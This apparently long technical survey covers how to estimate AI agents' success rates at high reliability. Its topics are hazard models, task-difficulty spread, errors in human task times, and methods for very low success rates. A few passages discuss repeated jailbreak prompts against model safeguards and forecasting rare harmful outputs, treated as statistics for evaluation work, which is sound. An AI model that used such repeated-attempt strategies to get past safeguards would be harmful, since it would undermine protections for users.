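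The Weibull curve does not match the human data well on very short tasks. Ord reads METR's graph as showing that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A Weibull curve through that point with a shape of 0.37 predicts that people fail 6.5% of ten-second tasks, far above the 0.5% to 1% on which METR based its ceiling. Part of the mismatch may come from participants who gave up on long tasks or lacked the expertise for them, which lowers the fitted shape. If so, the shape does not describe how people's hazard changes as they work, and the same may be true of the AI systems.

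A curve can also fit well when the explanation behind it is wrong. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the exponential curve on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved with short programs. For each of 22 system configurations, they sorted the problems by human time into six groups and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate. The median R², the share of the variation the line explains, was 0.92. Yet they consider the constant-hazard explanation a poor match for these problems, because solving one usually depends on finding a single mathematical idea, and little work remains after that in which to make a mistake.

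Their test is also weak at the ends. They dropped groups with no successes because the logarithm of zero is infinite, but those groups contain the most evidence about hard problems. On easy problems, the logarithm changes too little to affect the line. It is −0.01 at a success rate of 99% and −0.001 at 99.9%.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested an assumption behind all hazard stories, that a long task is a short one that continues. In the chains of arithmetic Zhao used, the same steps were harder when they were part of a longer task. Each step multiplied the previous result by one given number and added another, and a 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times on each of 100 chains at both lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when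 the task had 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when tested at 48 and 96 steps. For both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

Within the 48-step runs, failures also became more common as the task went on. Under a constant hazard, the probability of completing all 48 steps would equal the square of the probability of completing the first 24. In Zhao's first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that square. This implies a rising hazard, whereas Ord inferred a falling one from METR's data. The result shows that a rising hazard is possible, but not that hazards rise in software work, because the arithmetic chains are far simpler than METR's tasks and neither model is near the frontier. Zhao also proves that a falling success curve of the kind METR fits is compatible with falling, constant or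 rising hazards within tasks, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

Some extreme estimates can still be ruled out as implausible, such as a 99% horizon of a few billionths of a billionth of a second. The Weibull curve's 99.9% horizon of 0.7 seconds is already shorter than any task in METR's suite. Among the remaining curves, an explanation of how the AI fails can justify including a family of curves in the comparison, but not discarding the others. For the ten-hour system, the Weibull and logistic curves alone give a 99% horizon of between half a minute and two minutes, before allowing for error in their slopes or a flat stretch in the curve before 99%.

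## Differences between tasks of equal length

An AI system that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks might have an 80% chance of completing each task, or it might always complete 80% of the tasks and always fail the rest. The success curve is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a company that needs 99% reliability. In the second case, the company can find out which tasks the system completes and assign it only those. In the first, selecting among one-hour tasks doesn't help because each has a 20% chance of failure.

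Real systems fall between these extremes. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six attempts at the same task would all end the same way only 3% of the time.

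### Typical and marginal success rates

The typical success rate at a given length is the rate on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal success rate is the average over all tasks of that length. A company that knows only the length of the tasks it gives an AI will see the marginal rate. The success curve that Nguyen and Fithian define is also marginal.

Suppose that on tasks of average difficulty a system has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 1. In reality no task is average. Half of the tasks of any length are as hard for the system as average tasks five times longer, and the other half are as easy as average tasks five times shorter. On two-hour tasks the typical success rate is 83%, but the system completes 96% of the easy ones and only 50% of the hard ones, which makes a marginal rate of 73%. The hard tasks pull the average down by more than the easy ones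 raise it, because a success rate of 83% has little room to rise. Above ten hours the reverse happens, and the marginal rate is higher than the typical one. The marginal curve is therefore flatter:

| Success rate | Typical | Marginal | Logistic curve through the marginal 50% and 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 150 minutes | 72 minutes | 72 minutes |
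| 99% | 6.1 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 33 seconds |

The spread in difficulty leaves the 50% horizon unchanged and shortens the 99% horizon by a factor of 2.6. Extrapolation adds a further error because the average of two logistic curves is not logistic. It is flattest in the middle and steeper on short tasks, so an analyst who fits a logistic curve to the middle and extends it gets a 99% horizon of 33 seconds, less than a quarter of the true marginal value.

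A rare type of very hard task affects the horizons even more unevenly. If the system always fails 2% of tasks, whatever their length, and has the typical curve above on the rest, its 50% horizon drops only from 10 hours to 9.6, but it no longer has a 99% horizon. Ten tasks drawn at random would include none of the impossible ones 82% of the time. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon requires highly diverse tasks, partly because a less diverse suite could miss the type of task that the system fails in actual use.

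### Moss's 80% horizons and METR's replies

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated typical and marginal horizons from METR's data with a Bayesian item response model. Each task has its own slope, and its difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of its human time plus a random component. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal one about 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were typical ones and overstated what the systems could do by roughly a factor of ten.

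Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper, disagreed in the comments. METR's logistic fit uses every attempt at every task of about an hour, easy or hard, so its predicted success rate at one hour is close to the marginal rate. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length and could not have produced a typical horizon. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, added that only a model with an explicit term for differences in difficulty needs a separate step to average over them. In METR's simpler model, those differences already make the slope shallower.

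Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but did not accept that they were marginal, since METR never averages over a distribution of difficulty. Kwa and Barry's argument is stronger, because an analyst can estimate an average success rate directly from the observed successes, without modeling the distribution of difficulty. The logistic curve may have the wrong shape for that average, but that would not mean it estimates the wrong quantity.

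Moss's marginal 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes is also hard to reconcile with other results. It implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on four-minute tasks is below 80%, while METR's original horizons imply about 94%. Nguyen and Fithian's second model also averages over differences between tasks, yet for the strongest systems its curve is close to a simple logistic curve.

The spread in difficulty cannot by itself explain the gap between the typical and marginal 80% horizons. In Moss's fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. If difficulty follows a bell curve and all tasks share one slope, the typical horizon can be at most 3.7 times as long as the marginal one, however steep the slope. The estimates differ by a factor of about 26, so most of the gap presumably comes from letting the slope vary from task to task. For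 what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read Moss's results as about 110 minutes typical and 5 minutes marginal, compared with METR's 42, and could not explain the low marginal figure.

Barry had also built a Bayesian model and agreed that the marginal horizon was the right target. But the 80% horizons from Barry's model for recent leading systems were about twice METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter. Barry attributed this gap to how the two models treat METR's expert estimates of human time. Moss's model has a single parameter for the spread in difficulty, so errors in those estimates count as real differences between tasks. Barry's model handles estimated and timed tasks separately and defines the horizon only for the timed ones, which removes one source of spread and makes the curve steeper.

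Moss found this explanation plausible. Barry had offered it after only a quick look at Moss's code, and warned that the choice of data had probably raised the 80% horizons somewhat, since the 50% horizons were often higher too. The differences from METR's figures were also mostly within the uncertainty. Korenblit later refitted Moss's model to allow explicitly for error in the human times, and reported that assuming a considerably larger error for expert estimates changed the results little. Moss thought that 80% horizons calculated from the public data, which give one human time per task, depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

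### Errors in human times

Barry's March 2026 research note measured these errors. On tasks that several people had completed, their times varied around the geometric mean with a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm. Averaging reduces the error, so with two successful attempts about 80% of the recorded lengths should be within a factor of two of the true length. For expert estimates, METR used tasks that someone had estimated before people completed them, and the standard deviation was larger, at 1.05.

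Such errors flatten a success curve in the same way as differences in difficulty. Among the tasks rated at one hour, some actually take 20 minutes and others three hours, and the system's success rate on them is an average over these lengths. If every task had the error of an expert estimate, a true slope of 1 would appear as roughly 0.85. For a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a fit to such data would leave that horizon roughly unchanged but shorten the extrapolated 99% horizon from 6.1 minutes to 2.7.

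Errors in task length also affect the 50% horizon when it falls among the suite's longest tasks. These tasks are more likely than others to have overestimated lengths, so a strong system that completes them gets too much credit. When METR capped task lengths at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which suggests that the long horizons were not due to a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths.

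METR also extrapolated the horizons back to zero noise, as described earlier, with a method called simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. It created 200 noisier data sets at each of several noise levels and fitted an exponential trend to the resulting horizons. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
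| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 76 minutes | +9% |
| Ceiling of 0.995 | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 85 minutes | +11% |
| Shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 90 minutes | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 74 minutes | +9% |

Except with the shared slope, the correction lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon, as expected if noise had made the curve too shallow. The effect is much larger at 99%, where extending the standard logistic curve gives a horizon of 19 seconds before the correction and about 70 seconds after it.

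METR guesses that correcting for noise would lower the 50% horizons of leading systems by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. It suggests raising their 80% horizons by about 20%, with a range of 0 to 50%.

The correction also depends on the kind of error in the human times. SIMEX assumes that the recorded length is the true length plus independent noise. Zhao points out that the true lengths may instead be scattered independently around the recorded ones, which statisticians call Berkson error. This would happen if an expert gave the same estimate for a whole class of similar tasks. Adding noise changes the results in much the same way under either kind of error, so the simulation can't show which kind is present. If it is Berkson error, extending the trend back to zero noise corrects too much.

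Whether to correct errors in the human times depends on how the curve will be used. A company that times its own tasks as carefully as METR's best-measured ones should use the steeper, corrected curve. A company that guesses how long its tasks would take will get better predictions from a flatter curve, because its guesses also contain errors. In either case, the curve should still reflect real differences in difficulty between tasks. As Kwa put it, the aim is to correct the human times and stop at the marginal rate.

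### How often repeated attempts agree

Repeated attempts at the same task give evidence about how much tasks of equal length differ. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets in METR's data, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

Another measure is how much shorter tasks must be for several attempts in a row to succeed. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to find the task length at which four attempts all succeed half of the time. Averaged across AI systems, this length was 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the 1.1 suite. If tasks of equal length were equally hard, a system with a slope of 0.8 would need tasks eight times shorter.

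Agreement between attempts does not by itself show why tasks differ. An AI system may fail all six attempts at a task rated at one hour because the task is hard for every system, because it requires something this system can't do, or because it would actually take a person ten hours. Nguyen and Fithian's second model separates the first two causes. It gives each task a difficulty shared by all systems, and its correlation between attempts accounts for effects specific to one system on one task. Errors in the human times still affect the shared difficulty.

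### Why the curve cannot show how hazards change

Differences between tasks also weaken the argument that an AI system's hazard falls as it works through a task. Ord drew this conclusion from Hamilton's Weibull fits because the shape parameter was below 1 for every system. But a mixture of tasks with different hazards can produce a shape parameter below 1 even if the hazard doesn't fall during any single task.

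Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half are hard, with a half-life of two hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. On very short tasks, the average hazard is 18% per hour. At ten hours, almost none of the attempts at hard tasks are still on track, so nearly all remaining attempts are at easy tasks and the average hazard is 2.5% per hour. An analyst who sees only the combined success rates would infer that the hazard had dropped by a factor of seven. Ord warned of this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper on half-lives.

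Zhao worked out how far the ambiguity extends. In Zhao's model, the probability of completing task i is

p_i = exp(−Z_i (t/s)^k),

where s is a fixed time scale, Z_i measures how hard the task is for its length, and k is the Weibull shape parameter, here for a single task. Averaging p_i over the distribution of Z gives the success curve.

Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β, given a suitable distribution of Z. Similarly, a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 can come from any k of at least 0.6. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, k is 0.6 and the hazard really falls. If their difficulty varies, k could be higher, such as 1 or 2. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull fit to the combined results gave a shape of 0.53.

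More data of the same kind would not show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises, because the curves are identical at every task length. In this model, only a logistic slope above 1 is informative, because it requires a rising hazard. The slope is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard figures give a ratio of about a tenth, so falling, constant and rising hazards all remain possible.

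Repeated attempts can narrow this down. If two attempts at a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, the probability that both succeed is

p_i² = exp(−2Z_i (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z_i (2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

The last expression is the probability that one attempt succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. So two attempts at tasks of length t both succeed exactly as often as a single attempt succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. An analyst can measure both rates and solve for k. Here are the predictions for the ten-hour system with β = 0.8, all with the same success curve:

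| Shape k | Hazard within a task | Two attempts at a ten-hour task both succeed | One attempt succeeds equally often at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falling | 33% | 23.8 hours |
| 1 | constant | 36% | 20 hours |
| 2 | rising | 43% | 14.1 hours |

The same formula gives how much one success on a task raises the chance that a system will succeed at it again. This system has an 80% success rate on tasks of 106 minutes. If it has completed a task of that length once, it will succeed again 94% of the time if k = 2, compared with 83% if k = 0.8.

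Interpreting k as the shape of a hazard also requires assuming that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's data cannot test this assumption in most cases, because each task has only one length and METR records only whether the whole task succeeded. If early steps are harder in longer tasks, success rates fall faster with length, but a model in which early steps are equally hard at every length can fit those rates just as well with a larger k.

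### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao's arithmetic chains, described earlier, test the prefix assumption directly. Because each chain appears at both lengths, the comparison does not depend on which chains are hard. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. Its success rate was higher at the short length for 65 of the 100 chains, equal for 18 and lower for 17.

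The drop was 15.5 percentage points, and it was between 9.5 and 14 points in experiments with new chains. In one of these experiments, the extra errors were concentrated near the end of the short task. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when these were the last steps and 13.4% when the chain went on to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the chain had 96 steps. Some of the 96-step runs gave no readable answer, but the drop would still be at least 22.8 points if all the unreadable answers were counted as correct.

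Zhao then separately varied the length of the lists of numbers in the prompt and the number of answers requested. For Qwen3-8B, longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while the effect of requesting more answers was too small to distinguish from zero. For gpt-oss-20b, the two effects were 16.9 and 11.4 points. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less text than researchers usually use to study such losses. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and posed the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate returned to roughly the level for short chains.

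These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but it is unknown whether it fails on METR's tasks. A ten-hour task may well begin with a larger code base or longer instructions, and either could make its first hour harder than a one-hour task. An analyst who ignored such a difference would overestimate k and might wrongly infer a rising hazard.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data

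Zhao applied the method to both public releases of METR's data. Besides the prefix assumption, the analysis assumes that the success curve is logistic, that tasks vary in difficulty by the same amount at every length, and that METR's decisions about which tasks to run again did not depend on the results. None of these assumptions can be verified from the data.

No system's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1, which would indicate a falling hazard, in any of the main analyses. For stronger systems, the estimates were mostly above 1, indicating a rising hazard. Among systems with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval lay entirely above 1 for all five in the older release and for nine of ten in the newer one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of k was about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4.

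Attempts launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server, which makes their outcomes match more often and inflates the estimate of k. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of attempts from different batches. All five systems in the older release still had intervals above 1, but in the newer release only three of the five with enough such pairs did, and Opus 4.6 was not one of them.

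The choice of human times affects the result even more. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured times, none of the ten strong systems in the newer release had an interval for k wholly above 1. Random error in the human times should bias k downwards, so removing the expert estimates should have strengthened the evidence for a rising hazard. It weakened the evidence instead, and Zhao has not established why. The case for a rising hazard is therefore weak, but the data do not support a falling hazard either, which removes one reason to prefer a Weibull curve when extrapolating to 99%.

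## Estimating success rates too low to see in a few attempts

In METR's original procedure, each AI system makes eight attempts at every task. If all eight fail, the observed success rate is 0%, but the true rate can be much higher. A system with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

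(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After eight failures in eight attempts (n = 8), the upper limit on the success rate is 31%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. The formula also works for high success rates. Eight successes in eight attempts show only that the success rate is at least 69%, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299 successes in a row.

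If a system fails all eight attempts at a task, its success rate could be one in a million, or it could be one in ten, which would produce eight failures 43% of the time. Fitting a curve to such results doesn't show which rate is right. For example, if a system fails all 80 attempts at ten very hard tasks, a curve that predicts a success rate of one in a thousand on them has a total log loss only 0.08 higher than a curve that predicts one in a million. The assumed shape of the curve therefore determines the estimate, as it already does for the 10% horizon.

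Pooling the ten tasks lowers the limit. The 80 failures show that the average success rate on these ten tasks is at most 3.7%, but the limit for other tasks of the same length can be much higher. If the system always completes some tasks and never completes the rest, eight attempts at a task provide no more information than one, and the limit for other tasks is 26%.

### Sampling until the system succeeds

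The most direct way to estimate a very low success rate is to make more attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called PassUntil, which repeats a task until the system has succeeded r times and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts made. When the true rate p is small, the standard deviation of K is about 1/√r of its mean, so the relative error of the estimate depends almost entirely on r. With r = 100, the error is about 10% whether p is one in 100 or one in 100,000. However, the expected number of attempts is r/p, so it rises from 10,000 at the higher rate to 10 million at the lower one.

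To save computation, Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. With r = 1, 90% of the estimates lie between one third and 20 times the true rate. They are too high on average because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the average estimate is about seven in a thousand. The alternative estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased but needs at least two successes.

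Hu and colleagues trained two series of language models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the largest model in the first series had a pass rate of 5.990%, and their best method had predicted 5.987%. This was partly luck, since the same method's other three predictions were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The method also extrapolated only a short way, from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters. For problems the small models almost never solved, it filled in missing rates using the probability the models assigned to a reference answer. On three of eight further tasks, one or two of the smallest models still scored zero after 100,000 attempts per question.

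PassUntil is practical when an attempt takes seconds and guessing cannot succeed. Few evaluators could run 100,000 attempts at a task that takes an AI system hours.

### Averaging the logarithm of pass rates

OpenAI had already used low pass rates to predict a larger model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The forecast used an approximate power law,

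−E[ln(pass rate)] = αC^(−κ),

where C is the training compute, E is the average over a chosen set of problems, and α and κ are positive constants.

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates makes progress on hard problems easier to see. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 50% on one problem and 0.01% on another. If the second rate rises tenfold to 0.1%, the ordinary average stays at about 25%, but the geometric mean (the exponential of the average logarithm) roughly triples, from 0.7% to 2.2%.

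However, a single problem with no successes makes the average infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large sample. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also found that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

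This selection leaves out the problems with the lowest success rates and can inflate the rates of those that remain. If a model with a true success rate of one in a thousand on a problem makes 100 attempts, the problem is included only if at least one attempt succeeds, which makes the observed rate at least 1%.

To avoid the infinite average, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later averaged the pass rates before taking the logarithm, in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They also used a form of sampling until success, stopping at ten successes or 32,768 attempts per problem. Using the Pythia family of public models, they found that forecasts on school mathematics problems were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated ten times further.

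Their formula adds a constant for error that more compute cannot remove. For single attempts, this constant was about 2, so the pass rate could never exceed e^(−2), or 14%. GPT-4 had scored 92% on the same benchmark in 2023, although OpenAI had trained it on part of the benchmark's training set. The constant therefore applies to the Pythia models at best, and a formula that fits well at low pass rates can be a poor guide to high ones.

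Other researchers exclude low scores from the fit. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, using only runs that score at least five points above chance because lower scores are too noisy. It predicts the accuracy of training runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error below three percentage points. An error of three points is small enough for forecasting an ordinary benchmark score, but it is 30 times as large as a success rate of one in a thousand.

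### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

Low success rates matter more when a system gets many attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially in k. But researchers found that across sets of mathematics problems, and of prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, the share with no success after k attempts often falls more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the difference to the distribution of success rates across tasks.

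In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, a system's success rate is 10% on 800, 1% on 160, 0.1% on 32 and 0.01% on the remaining 8.

| Attempts per task | Tasks still unsolved | Success rate of most of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 463 | 10% |
| 100 | 95 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.01% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the number of unsolved tasks by about five. Within each group, the number of unsolved tasks falls exponentially, but once a group is mostly solved, most of the remaining unsolved tasks belong to the next group, which is a fifth as large and ten times as hard. The total number of unsolved tasks therefore falls close to a power law with exponent log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7.

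Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general rule that if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls as k^(−b) for large k. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1).

A power law ends when there are no harder tasks left. In the example, the number of the eight hardest tasks still unsolved falls exponentially after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, did not follow a power law. Every prompt in the test got past the model's safeguards within the attempts available. If the eight hardest tasks were impossible, the number unsolved would never fall below eight. After 100 attempts per task, the number unsolved in the two cases would differ by less than 0.1 on average.

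With only eight attempts each, about 530 of the 1,000 tasks would score zero, and about 340 of those would have a true success rate of 10%. A second evaluation would also produce about 530 zeros, but only about 320 tasks would score zero both times. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports the same instability in labels that mark training problems as too hard. A model that gives every problem the same success rate can match the number of problems labelled too hard, but it mispredicts the overlap between two evaluations by 0.19 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

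More attempts separate hard tasks from impossible ones only gradually. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. Tmax-9B, a small model, succeeded in 55% of attempts and solved 84% of the tasks at least once. It failed all 32 attempts at each of the remaining 16%, but the upper limit for its success rate on each of those tasks is still 9%.

To predict results for a larger k, analysts often plot the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of k and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the plotted points come from the same attempts and have unequal variances, so ordinary regression is unsuitable. In their tests, some lines predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues had instead sorted the tasks into bins by success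 rate, with all tasks with no observed successes in the lowest bin, and fitted a distribution to the result. Their method's predictions for large k were consistently too low.

Kazdan and colleagues assume that success rates follow a beta distribution and fit it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task, so tasks with no successes need no special treatment. They also direct new attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes so far. In comparisons with 10,000 attempts per problem, their predictions for k up to 1,000 were the most accurate, but that was too few attempts to check success rates below about one in 10,000. A beta distribution also implies that the system will eventually solve every task, so it cannot represent impossible ones.

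### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

Evaluators can estimate success rates too low for direct sampling by splitting a long task into parts. Suppose a task has four milestones that a system must pass in order, and it has a 10% chance of passing each one it reaches. It then completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average, and 400 full attempts would have a 96% chance of all failing. Evaluators can instead test each milestone separately, starting the system from a state in which the earlier ones are complete. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the product of the four observed rates has a standard error of about 64% of the true rate for the whole task, which is imprecise but gives the right order of magnitude.

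Multiplying the milestone probabilities gives the exact success rate for the whole task if each one is the probability of passing that milestone from the states the system reaches in full runs. Prepared states can differ from these. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the system settles on a workable approach at the start in 10% of runs. It passes both milestones in those runs and neither in the others. Fresh attempts at each milestone succeed 10% of the time, so the product is 1%, but the system completes the whole task 10% of the time.

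Prepared states can also make the estimate too high, for instance if a person writes a tidier partial solution than the system would have produced. An estimate from prepared states would have been too high in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, where Qwen3-8B made fewer errors after restarting from the correct intermediate result.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks, with 100 full attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone. When they counted a full attempt as successful only if the system submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order, the observed rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. When they graded only the final answer, the observed rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Systems had reached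 the right answer without following the prescribed steps.

Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, and expect larger errors on more complex ones. The success rates on their tasks were high enough to measure with 100 full attempts, so the test does not show how well the method works for rates of one in 10,000.

If every attempt at every milestone fails, the estimated product of the success rates is zero, but the failures still put an upper limit on the true product. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers four milestones with ten failures at each. If the success rate at every milestone were above 8.8%, the chance that all 40 attempts would fail would be less than 2.5%. At 97.5% confidence, the product is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would lower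 the limit only to 8.8%.

The risk this leaves over many attempts depends on whether a failure erases the system's progress. If every failure sends the system back to the start, these 40 failures show that its chance of finishing is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts at single milestones, or 185 by a more exact calculation. If the system keeps its progress, the 1% limit holds for only up to 10 such attempts. These figures assume that success rates in actual use never exceed those from the prepared states, which the test cannot check.

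Some methods continue from the system's own partial attempts instead of from prepared states. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses multilevel splitting, which requires a score for how close an attempt is to the rare outcome. The algorithm discards attempts that score below a threshold, copies and varies the rest, and repeats this with higher thresholds. The estimate is the product of the shares of attempts kept in each round. The method doesn't require anyone to prescribe the steps, but it works well only if the score predicts eventual success well.

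Højmark and colleagues recommended a related method, weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The method regularly shifts the sampling budget towards partial outputs that seem more likely to lead to the rare event, based on the model's internal representations. Liu and colleagues report that it gives more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling. They tested it on safety-related outputs of language models, which take much less compute to sample than attempts at long tasks.

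### Extrapolating from the highest observed rates

Someone worried about misuse may care less about the average success rate than about the highest rate among a very large number of inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small sample. For each query, they estimate the probability p that a response shows a given behaviour, and convert it to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then take the ten highest scores and fit the line

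ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, provides the justification, because the upper tails of many distributions approach this form.

A straight line in these units means that −ln p falls as a power of n. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by two thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast is that one query in 100,000 has a probability above 1.7%.

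Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the highest probability of a specific harmful output, their extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 900 queries and a target of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

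The same method could be applied to success curves by replacing the queries with tasks of a given length and forecasting the success rate on the easiest of, say, 10,000 such tasks. But the fit needs ten tasks with measurable success rates. Jones and colleagues calculated most of their probabilities directly from the model, which is possible for one fixed output but not for a long task with many solutions. When they had to sample responses, they drew 100 per query, and 500 when fewer than ten queries had shown the behaviour.

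The forecasts also depend on the small sample containing the kinds of query that matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the same type for 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. It used a random 30% of the data for fitting and the rest for testing. If the split was by paraphrase, nearly every request appeared in both parts, which makes the test easier than forecasting for new requests.

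Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast error into noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of input missing from the sample. With the standard fitting method, noise usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature can make it too high or too low, and missing inputs make it too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

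## Checking calibration for rare and near-certain outcomes

A single attempt cannot show whether a prediction of 99.9% was right, so analysts group many attempts with similar predictions. A success curve is calibrated if the observed success rates match the predicted ones. For example, events with a predicted probability of about 80% should happen about 80% of the time (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021, *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*).

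The usual check is a reliability diagram. The analyst sorts the attempts into bins by predicted probability and plots each bin's observed success rate against its average prediction. If the curve is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the curve predicted too high a success rate for that bin.

### What ten equal bins hide

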